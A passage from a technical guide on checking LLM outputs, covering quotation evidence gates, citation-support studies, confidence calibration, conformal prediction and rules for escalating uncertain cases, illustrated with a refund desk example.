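    quote = " ".join(quote.split())
    ticket = " ".join(ticket.split())
    return quote != "" and quote in ticket
```

The first two lines make line breaks and double spaces irrelevant. The test for an empty quotation is necessary because every text contains the empty string.

### A genuine quotation that proves nothing

Suppose the model returns this for the original ticket, with the other fields left out here:

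```
{"opened": false, "opened_quote": "returned on 28 March"}
```

The object fits the schema, and the existence check passes because the ticket contains the quoted words. The rule check then approves the refund because the object lists the item as unopened and returned after 25 days. But the quotation gives only the date of the return, so it doesn't show whether the customer opened the box.

Models that pad a list to reach a minimum count often do the same thing, filling it with real text of the wrong kind. A minimum quotation length wouldn't help much, because this quotation has 20 characters. Only the fourth step, in which a reader must check whether the passage is relevant to the claim, can catch the mistake.

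### The medical billing contract

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a gate of this kind into a system for checking medical bills. A bill lists services by code, and the system decides whether the fee catalog and the doctor's notes support every item. The catalog is invented but imitates the German fee schedule for doctors, with 14 codes in each of two releases. The system works in four stages:

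1. Ordinary code finds the catalog release in force on the treatment date. It checks that the release contains each code, that the total quantity stays within the maximum, and that no two codes on the bill exclude each other.
2. For each item with a rule, a language model reads the notes and the details that the rule requires. It returns one of three verdicts: the notes support the item, the notes contradict it, or a required detail is missing. The first two verdicts need a quotation from the notes. The third needs a list of the missing details, since nobody can quote an absence.
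3. The evidence gate discards any quotation that doesn't occur word for word in the notes, or that contains no letter or digit. If a verdict of support or contradiction has no quotation left, the gate replaces it with "decision basis incomplete".
4. Code combines all the results, and the most severe one decides the bill.

| Priority | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not supported | A broken catalog rule or a contradiction in the notes |
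| 2 | Not evaluable | No applicable rule, a failed model call or no valid quotation |
| 3 | Insufficient documentation | A missing detail |
| 4 | Supported | Every item and every rule check passed |

This design is fail-closed, because a failed call or a missing quotation can never end in "supported". It also prevents a model's overall verdict from contradicting its item results. One bill listed the code I1, which isn't in the catalog. When Qwen3 14B judged the whole bill in a single prompt, it correctly labeled the item as having no applicable rule but approved the bill anyway. Under the contract, the program derives the outcome from the item results, so the same bill came out as "not evaluable".

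Hölter and colleagues tested four open models on 36 short cases, which Claude Fable 5 drafted and two of the researchers revised. They tested each model with the full contract, with the contract without the lists of required details, and with a single prompt containing the whole catalog.

| Model | Full contract | Without required details | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 (0) | 31 (2) | 35 (0) |
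| MedGemma 27B | 22 (5) | 20 (10) | 19 (14) |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 (0) | 31 (3) | 32 (2) |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 (1) | 32 (1) | 32 (0) |

*Correct outcomes out of 36, with false acceptances in parentheses.*

MedGemma improved the most. With a single prompt, it approved 14 of the 27 bills it should have rejected or held, compared with 5 under the contract. The evidence gate accounts for only part of this improvement, because it was also active in the middle column, where MedGemma still approved 10. Listing the required details accounts for the rest. With those lists, MedGemma recognized 5 of the 14 items with missing information, up from none without them.

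The contract lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 35 of 36 bills to 28, and it had no false acceptances to prevent because the model made none with a single prompt. The lists may have made the model too strict. One entry requires the type of wound and adds "small, superficial, uncomplicated" without stating whether the notes must mention all three. The task was also easy to handle with a single prompt because the catalog has only 28 entries. A real fee schedule might not fit in a prompt as easily, and 36 cases are too few to settle small differences.

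Across the four models and both versions of the contract, the gate downgraded 21 of roughly 630 verdicts, 19 of which had been right. In one case, the notes explicitly recorded that the doctor had not carried out an examination listed on the bill. Gemma's verdict correctly identified the contradiction but included no quotation, so the gate changed it from "not supported" to "not evaluable". The practice wouldn't have been paid either way, but a person would now have to look at the bill. That extra work is acceptable if an auditor needs to see the evidence for each verdict, but the gate did very little to filter out wrong verdicts here.

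The contract approves a bill only if every item has a quotation that passed the gate, so all five of MedGemma's false acceptances came with words that occurred in the notes. Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that the gate checks whether a quotation is present, not whether it is relevant, and that a single matching letter is enough to pass. They didn't score the quotations for relevance.

### Matching words and matching meaning

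A stricter gate can require the matching words to point to only one answer. *LOGIC* (Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on changes to aircraft wiring. A new version of an electrical design may reassign a connector pin, use a thicker wire and replace a component, while an engineer's request may concern only the pin. The model must pick the relevant changes from a list of 4, 16 or 64, or abstain. The gate keeps a pick only if the request contains a complete piece of text from that change's record, such as a part's identifier or name, and no other record on the list contains the same text.

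The benchmark has 144 requests with an answer and 24 without one. Three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families answered them all.

| Requests | Gate alone | Models alone | Models with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 with a literal clue, such as an identifier | 1.00 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.80–0.89 |
| 48 that test meaning | 0.69 | 0.41–0.62 | 0.49–0.68 |
| 12 of those 48, which describe a change by its connections | 0.00 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.00 |

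*F1 scores for picking the right changes. The last zero follows from the design, because the gate only removes picks.*

The perfect score in the first row is expected because Shoaib and colleagues wrote those requests to contain a recoverable clue. In the last row, the requests identify a wire only by what it connects, so there is no text to match and the gate discards every answer, right or wrong. On the 48 requests that test meaning, 71 of the 73 picks with literal support were right, but so were 31 of the 130 picks without it. A missing match is therefore a reason to doubt a pick but doesn't show that it is wrong.

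Shoaib and colleagues also tried a rule that makes the model abstain when none of its picks has literal support. On the 24 requests with no right answer, unsafe reports fell from 10 to 4 for Qwen and from 20 to 4 for the other two models. But the share of answerable requests that the models answered also fell, by 16.0 to 27.1 percentage points. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the first results, so it still needs testing on new cases.

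For each model, all four remaining unsafe reports came from the six requests with conflicting instructions. Such a request contains support for a change and something incompatible with it, but the gate checks only for the support. A refund ticket can have the same problem. Suppose the customer writes "I never opened it" in one message and "I opened it to check the color" in the next. The first sentence passes any check that it appears in the ticket and, read alone, a check that it supports the claim that the item is unopened, so whoever judges support has to see the whole ticket.

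### Checking numbers as they appear on the screen

Numbers are easier to check than sentences because a program can compare them directly. In Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, the World Bank's Aivin Solatorio proposes checking every figure at the moment of display. The system first retrieves a set of data records. Each record has an identifier and contains an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value $v^*$ and a unit. The model must wrap each number it writes in a tag with the identifier of a record. Before the text reaches the user, a program looks up the record and compares its value with the displayed value $\hat v$, under a policy that the developer has chosen:

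| Policy | The number passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\hat v=v^*$ |
| Rounded to $d$ places | $\text{round}_d(\hat v)=\text{round}_d(v^*)$ |
| Alias | $\hat v$ times a permitted scale, such as 1,000 for "K", equals $v^*$ |
| Tolerance | $\hat v$ is within a set margin of $v^*$ and the text includes a word such as "about" |

A number that passes the check gets a visible mark, one that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag gets neither. In Solatorio's example, the record for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 contains 5.69201612823412, and the model wrote 5.69%. The policy requiring an exact match produced a warning, but a policy that rounds to two decimal places would have accepted the figure.

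Solatorio proves several properties of the scheme. The main one is soundness, meaning that every marked number matches some record under the policy. Another is that the model can't forge the mark by writing a check mark in its text, because the display program adds the real one. The proofs are short because the program is built to add a mark only after finding a match, but they leave out issues that matter more in practice.

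The scheme assumes that the model chose the right record, because it compares the value and unit but not the sentence around them. If the model wrote that *inflation* was 5.69% and attached the tag for economic growth, the number would pass. The scheme also assumes that the records are true and the policy is sensible. The rounding rule rounds both numbers, so under rounding to whole numbers a displayed 6.4 would match a recorded 5.7, since both round to 6. Comparing the displayed number with the rounded record would close that gap. The scheme is fail-closed only for the mark, so unverified numbers still appear on the screen, and a hurried reader may not notice that a mark is missing. Solatorio reports no measurements of how reliably models attach the tags.

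In a related setting, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They labeled 256 numerical claims by hand and compared them with the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

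Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker, which uses no language model, also scores how well the words around a number identify a particular result, and compares that score with the scores for decoy numbers close to the real one. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators judged 78 (92%) traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all the claims it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore send uncertified claims to a person instead of treating them as false. A language model with the same evidence accepted more of the correctly attributed claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

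The refund desk can use a version of this for the two dates. If the program looks up the order by its number and compares `purchase_date` with the purchase date in that record, the model cannot choose the record. The program can't check `opened` this way because no such record exists for it.

### A shared evidence record

A gate can also restrict what the model may cite. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act. One set of agents retrieves passages and puts them in a shared record. Two other agents then argue, one for the worker and one for the employer. These two have no search tool and can cite only passages in the record, so they can't cite a section that no agent retrieved.

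A legal rule often has a proviso, an exception that follows it, so a genuine quotation of the rule alone would be misleading. The system helps prevent this by storing each proviso with a link to its rule when it splits up the statute. The retrieval agents can follow the link.

Two checks follow the debate. A Citation Checker, which is ordinary code, confirms that each cited passage is in the record and that the quotation occurs in it word for word. A Trust Auditor gives each claim a score:

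$$\text{trust}=0.35\,\text{validity}+0.25\,\text{fidelity}+0.20\,\text{provenance}+0.20\,\text{confidence}$$

Validity is the share of cited passages that exist in the record, and fidelity is the share of quotations found word for word. Provenance is a score from the retrieval stage, and confidence is the arguing agent's own estimate. None of the four terms measures whether the passage supports the claim, so a genuine but irrelevant quotation gets the full 0.60 for validity and fidelity, the same as a relevant one. The auditor's language model checks for contradictions and missing exceptions, but its findings don't affect the score.

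A legal reviewer labeled a set of claims as faithful or unfaithful, and the system uses these labels to set a score threshold for accepting new claims that keeps the rate of false acceptances at or below 10% on average. On 500 test questions, the rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided which claims to trust. The 10% limit is guaranteed only if future claims resemble the labeled ones.

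| Checks in use | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8.9% |
| Citation Checker only | 7.5% |
| Trust Auditor only | 4.8% |
| Both | 1.2% |

The word-for-word check barely reduced unsupported claims when used alone, but was much more useful combined with the auditor. Restricting the arguing agents to the shared record reduced the share of unsupported claims from 6.4% to 1.2%. Faria and colleagues attribute this drop to the fact that agents searching freely mostly cited real text that was missing from the record, which the checker could not verify. The drop may therefore reflect more checkable citations as much as better-supported claims. The paper's "fidelity" and "internal faithfulness" scores need the same caution, because both count quotations that exist.

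### How often citations support their claims

Research assistants that search the web and write cited reports give the best view of existence and support as separate properties. *DeepTRACE*, an auditing method, gives a clear definition. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}},\qquad \text{thoroughness}=\frac{\sum_{ij}C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}F_{ij}}$$

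In the worked example from *DeepTRACE* (2025), four of an answer's seven citations support their statements, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources contain ten supporting links, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For every citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two.

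| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranks first in the table for working links but nearly last for support, so a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Support also fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

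The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because a citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one, and the judge marks uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports different figures from other tests: citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another reached 65% for citation quality. A developer can't assume any of these rates will hold for a new system, because the tasks and judges differ and the models are already a generation or more old. But all the tests found real sources cited for claims they don't support.

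*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through three open research systems in which several agents pass text to one another. Agents that worked from one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. Among word-for-word excerpts, 3.8% in the AI-Q system and 6.4% in MS-Agent were misleading because they had lost their context. MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had errors in 0.9% of sentences. When AI-Q's search agent summarized several documents at once, 62.0% of its sentences had an error of fact or citation. In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors began with the agent that writes the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling this agent to avoid uncited information and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by 5%.

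Exact quotations are therefore not always more accurate than a careful summary, and they can't establish that the source supports the claim. They are still worth requiring, because a program can confirm that the words exist, and a reader can start from one passage instead of searching a whole document. But quotations can lose their context, as the earlier excerpts did. If a ticket says "I can't promise that it came back unopened", a model could quote "it came back unopened" exactly and leave out the writer's doubt.

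### Legal tools and invented cases

Citations to sources that don't exist have caused the most public trouble in law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. Those rates include wrong answers and real citations that don't support the answer, as well as invented cases. The evaluation first appeared in 2024, and the products have changed since.

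Checking that a cited source exists is simple only with a complete index. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the measured rate of false legal citations depends on how much of the law the reference index covers, because a real case missing from the index looks invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, add that AI systems, like people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases, are at a disadvantage in checking citations.

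*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim needs an authority that supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. Checking a citation against an index, even a complete one, shows only that the cited decision exists. The decision could still come from the wrong state, or a later court could have overturned it.

### How well automatic support checkers work

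If a program can't judge support, a language model can try. Its performance varies a lot with the task:

| Checker | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven models (*PARCEL*) | Is a legal claim supported by a given court opinion? | 97% accuracy |
| GPT-5 Mini (Hirsch and colleagues) | What kind of error, if any, does a sentence in a research system contain? | 76% agreement with human labels |
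| Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B (*CuraView*) | Does a sentence in a hospital discharge summary contradict the patient's record? | Finds 90.9% of contradictions; 76.5% of its alarms are right |
| GPT-5 with search tools (Liu and colleagues) | Which citations in a legal brief are false? | Finds 84.4% of errors; F1 score of 55.0% |

The 97% comes from PARCEL, a benchmark built from New York court decisions and introduced in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026). It has 3,396 claims, each of which the decision supports, refutes or doesn't address. The checker receives the full text of the decision, so its job is similar to reading a refund ticket. Even the best models accepted some unsupported claims, and missing support was harder for them to detect than contradiction. This is a problem for the refund desk, because the dangerous ticket there is one that doesn't mention the seal.

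Accuracy dropped most on claims that mention a plausible earlier case that the decision never cites. A program could catch many of these by searching the decision for the case's name. This existence check is worth running even when a good model judges support, because it helps where the model is weak and takes almost no compute.

Liu and colleagues' task is harder because the checker has to find the sources itself. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. If its recall and F1 score cover the same set of citations, its precision was about 41%, so about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer checking one brief could tolerate that, but a refund desk that held every flagged ticket would soon have a long queue.

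*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into four grades: strong support, weak support, no support and contradiction. The downgrade rule therefore has intermediate grades to use. For example, a long-term prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, is only weak support for the claim that a patient has diabetes, because the record contains no explicit diagnosis. The figures in the table cover only contradictions, and the test sentences include errors that another model planted. Natural errors may be harder or easier to find.

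### An evidence gate for the refund desk

For the refund desk, the gate only has to check one field, `opened`. If the value is true or false, the program runs `quote_exists`. It then gives a second model the whole ticket, with the quotation marked, and asks whether the ticket states that the customer opened the item, states that the customer didn't, does neither, or contradicts itself. The second model doesn't see the proposed decision, so the decision can't influence its answer. The program keeps the original value only if the answer matches it. Otherwise it sets `opened` to null and recalculates the decision with the policy function.

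Suppose the model returns false for `opened` on five different tickets:

| Quotation | In the ticket? | What the ticket establishes | Value after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the seal is intact" | No | Not asked | null |
| "returned on 28 March" | Yes | Neither | null |
| "in its original box" | Yes | Neither, though it is weak support | null |
| "it came back unopened", after "I can't promise that" | Yes | Neither | null |
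| "item came back unopened", from a clerk's note | Yes | The customer didn't open it | false |

The third row is most likely to go wrong, because a second model may misread the box the same way as the first. The field's definition should settle such cases in advance by stating that packaging alone isn't evidence.

When a quotation fails, a downgrade is safer than a retry. An error message requesting a valid quotation encourages the model to search the ticket for other words to copy, and it can find plenty even when the ticket doesn't address the claim. The new quotation would probably pass the first check, so only the second could catch an unsupported claim.

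The gate can catch unsupported claims but not omissions. If a clerk has noted that the item came back unopened but the model returns null for `opened`, there is no quotation to test, and the customer waits for a refund that the shop already has grounds to pay. Asking the second model the same question whenever `opened` is null would find many of these cases, but would add one call for each such ticket.

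## Deciding when to abstain or send a case to a person

The evidence gate returns "insufficient evidence" for the silent refund ticket, but the customer still expects an answer. The desk has abstained, meaning it has declined to give a substantive answer. It can escalate the case to a stronger model, another check or a person. Escalating everything would defeat the purpose of the system, so the desk needs a rule for choosing cases. A good rule depends on how likely an answer is to be wrong and how likely a reviewer is to notice the error, and both are hard to measure.

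### Five triggers

| Trigger | What it can catch | What gets past it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed check | A broken policy rule, or a quotation that isn't in the ticket | Wrong facts that satisfy the rules | Hold the ticket |
| Missing evidence, such as an escape value or an undecided solver verdict | A ticket that doesn't mention the seal | A fact that the model invented | Ask the customer or inspect the item |
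| Low model confidence | Cases the model finds hard | Confident mistakes | Try a stronger model |
| Disagreement between models | Mistakes that only one of them makes | Mistakes they share | Ask a person |
| High stakes | Expensive errors, however confident the model is | Many small errors | Ask a person |

The desk should always act on the first two, because each identifies a specific defect. Missing evidence should go to someone who can obtain it. If the ticket doesn't mention whether the customer opened the box, neither a stronger model nor a clerk who only rereads the ticket can find out.

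Disagreement between models is more useful when they come from different families. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers found the most errors, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers and produced no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from another family found fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

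### A model that can only choose

A confidence trigger uses a numerical score, and some models now return little besides such scores. One is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains that a developer supplies data and questions, and Jev picks from named options, rates the input against a rubric or answers a yes-or-no question. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

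Jev's developers claim it is immune to hallucinations. The blogger Goedecke (2026) calls this claim "a semantic dodge" in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*. If the options for the color of the sky are blue, red and yellow, Jev can't invent a fourth color, but it can still answer "red".

The list works like a closed list in a schema. The probabilities of its options must add up to 1 whatever the ticket contains, and the program picks the option with the highest probability. When the ticket lacks the information needed to decide, the program could still pick "approve", even if "insufficient evidence" is on the list.

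TypeSafe's own refund example is safer because Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. If Jev is wrong, the message could go to the wrong place, but the mistake couldn't cause a payment by itself.

### Calibration and coverage

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* gives the example of retina scans. If a calibrated system assigns each of ten scans an 80% chance of disease, about eight of the patients have it. A common measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

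$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total.

Choosing which cases to escalate requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which answers are wrong. Scores can also separate answers perfectly while being badly calibrated, as when a model assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. AUROC measures this separation, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

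If the desk accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, a higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself. It should also lower the error rate among accepted answers. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study from September, measured this on 4,850 judgments about which of two replies is better or whether an answer fits the evidence supplied with it:

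| Jev's confidence | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 11.5% |
| At least 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 2.2% |

*Calculated from the study's counts.*

Even at a reported confidence of 1, about one answer in 45 disagreed with the benchmark's label, although some of those labels are wrong.

### When review is worth its cost

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $E$ the cost of accepting a wrong one and $R$ the cost of a review. If review always finds the right answer, the desk should accept when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of review:

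$$(1-p)E<R\quad\text{or}\quad p>1-\frac{R}{E}$$

Suppose a wrong refund costs $50 and a review costs $4. The threshold is 1 − 4/50, so the desk should accept only answers with more than a 92% chance of being right. At exactly 92%, the expected loss is 0.08 × $50 = $4, the same as the cost of a review.

The same formula covers high-stakes cases, because higher stakes raise $E$. When an error costs $2,000, the threshold is 99.8%. To be 95% sure that a group of answers is at least that accurate, the desk would need to check about 1,500 of them and find no errors. Requiring a person to approve every large refund is easier to defend.

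Reviewers miss errors, which changes the rule. If they fix a share $c$ of the wrong answers they see, and leave the right ones alone, a review removes only that share of the expected loss. The desk should then accept when

$$p>1-\frac{R}{cE}$$

With $c=0.8$, the threshold falls from 92% to 90%. Less reliable reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, because each review prevents less harm.

### Overconfidence

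The rule depends on the true chance that an answer is right, but the desk has only the model's estimate. If the model gives each of 100 answers a 95% chance of being right, the desk expects five errors, costing $250. Reviewing all 100 would cost $400, so the desk accepts them without review. If only 80 are actually right, the errors cost $1,000.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a similar rule on ten models. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and abstaining earned nothing, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

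$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

(The refund desk's rule is the same. Compared with a $4 review, accepting a right answer saves $4 and accepting a wrong one loses $46, so $\lambda$ is 11.5 and the threshold is again 92%.)

The models barely changed how often they abstained when the prompt included penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference either. Wang and colleagues applied the formula outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

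But every score stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would still have been better. The rule was sound, but it relied on inaccurate confidence estimates. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 88.8%, with a calibration error of 49.9 points. The exam is unusually hard, so calibration errors would probably be smaller at a refund desk.

Prompting can improve confidence estimates. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warned models that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. On tests of whether a text is faithful to its source, this prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, generally lost accuracy under the same prompt, while newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, mostly kept it.

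A correction fitted on one kind of case may not suit another. Li, Miao and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to sharpen or soften all of a model's probabilities. They fitted it on a small sample from each of three benchmarks, and it improved Jev's probabilities on one but worsened them on the other two. The refund desk should therefore check a sample of its own tickets and count how many answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right.

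### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction turns unreliable probabilities into a guarantee without assuming that the model is calibrated. For a 90% guarantee, the refund desk could follow these steps:

1. Take 99 past tickets with known right decisions, and have the model assign a probability to each of the three permitted decisions.
2. Give each ticket a score of one minus the probability of the right decision, so that a high score means the model did badly.
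3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. On a new ticket, keep every decision whose score is at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If only one decision remains, the desk accepts it. With probabilities of 0.55 for "approve", 0.35 for "insufficient evidence" and 0.10 for "deny", two decisions remain and the ticket goes to a person. With $n$ labeled tickets and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The set $C(X)$ for a new ticket $X$ then contains the right decision $Y$ with probability

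$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\geq 1-\alpha$$

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that answering "I don't know" amounts to returning the set of all possible answers. Their method offers a middle ground between that and a specific answer by making an uncertain claim vaguer. Asked for the largest US city, a model that leans toward Los Angeles might say "a coastal city". That could help a person, but a program that processes refunds still needs a definite decision.

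The guarantee assumes the labeled tickets and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, and the labels are right. A new product line or a change of policy can break the first assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all tickets, including those the desk escalates. If 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right decision, as a 90% guarantee allows, and all 100 are among 500 tickets the desk accepts, a fifth of the accepted decisions are wrong.

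A desk that wants to limit errors among accepted answers has to calibrate for that directly. Learn-Then-Test, which Jiang and colleagues use, does this by treating each candidate threshold as too risky until the labeled cases provide strong enough evidence that it isn't.

### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Li, Miao and colleagues built a cascade in which Jev judges first. If its largest probability reaches a threshold, its verdict is final. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the case without being given Jev's answer. On 1,610 pairs of replies, with a threshold of 0.9 chosen beforehand, the cascade escalated 31.5% of cases, which included 85% of Jev's errors. It scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

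That average is mostly due to RewardBench, a benchmark on which Jev alone was about as good as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the cascade escalated 65% of cases and saved only a third of the cost. In a later live test on 570 pairs from two difficult sources, the cascade matched GPT-6's score of 90.2% by escalating 74% of cases. Jev alone scored 76.1%.

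The method for choosing a threshold matters. For each candidate, the researchers counted how often the cascade did better or worse than GPT-6 on a labeled sample. Taking the cheapest threshold whose average loss was within two percentage points failed in 40% to 50% of simulations, because the real loss turned out to be larger. They got better results by allowing for sampling error:

$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\geq -0.02$$

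Here $\bar d$ is the average difference in accuracy, $s_d$ is its standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of labeled cases. With about 100 labels, the failure rate fell to about 5%.

Setting a confidence threshold doesn't help when confidence doesn't track errors. When the worse of two replies was written more elaborately, Jev was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs to which it gave a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95. When the styles matched, it was wrong on 7 of 136. On general responses with no reference text to check them against, Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498. The other two models tested on these responses did just as poorly. The elaborate replies are more worrying for a refund desk, since a long and plausible explanation can accompany an unsupported decision.

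Escalating a case to another model also helps only if that model is right where the first one is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found little sign of this when Jev and three inexpensive language models graded texts such as student essays and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points.

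On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A mathematics answer can be checked, whereas an essay grade depends partly on the raters' conventions, which the models may not have known. Reading a refund ticket falls in between, because two models may misread "in its original box" in the same way.

### How evidence changes abstention

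A model may also abstain on its own, without a confidence threshold. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (August 2026) studied when this happens. They split medical multiple-choice questions into one statement per option and had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 label each statement as true, false or unknown. The models used either their own knowledge or only a chain of reasoning taken from a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

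| Model and evidence | Accuracy when forced to choose | Coverage with "unknown" allowed | Accuracy on answered statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, own knowledge | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5, supplied reasoning | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, own knowledge | 84.3% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, supplied reasoning | 93.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Both models abstained more often with supplied reasoning, especially DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 0.3% to 3.6%. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that structured evidence makes abstention selective. The table supports this only weakly, because allowing "unknown" improved accuracy on the answered statements by less than half a point. GPT-5.5 would have got roughly 84% of its abstentions right if forced to choose, assuming its other answers stayed the same. (Answering "false" every time would get 75%, since three of the four options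 are wrong.)

The instructions may explain the increase. With supplied reasoning, the models weren't allowed to use outside medical knowledge, so they had to write "unknown" when the text didn't cover an option, even if that knowledge would have supplied the answer. This behavior suits a refund desk, because a model's general knowledge of how customers behave isn't evidence about one particular box.

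The researchers also used abstention to trigger a second check. GPT-5.5 first wrote its own reasoning and labeled the four options. If it marked any of them "unknown", the program looked up that option in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, and the model reassessed all four. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. Part of the gain comes from answering more often, because "unknown" counts as an error in the underlying accuracy figures. The lookup can also help by supplying new information, as an email to the customer could for the silent ticket.

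### Training models to leave a case open

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained models to withhold a conclusion. Their dataset has 731 cases from accident reports, vehicle-defect investigations and server failures. A model requests evidence over several turns, then either names a cause and closes the case or leaves it open and lists what is missing.

In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the official report left the cause of the power loss undetermined. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B reported a serious engine defect and closed the case, but after training it left the case open and cited the unsupervised test and the missing maintenance records.

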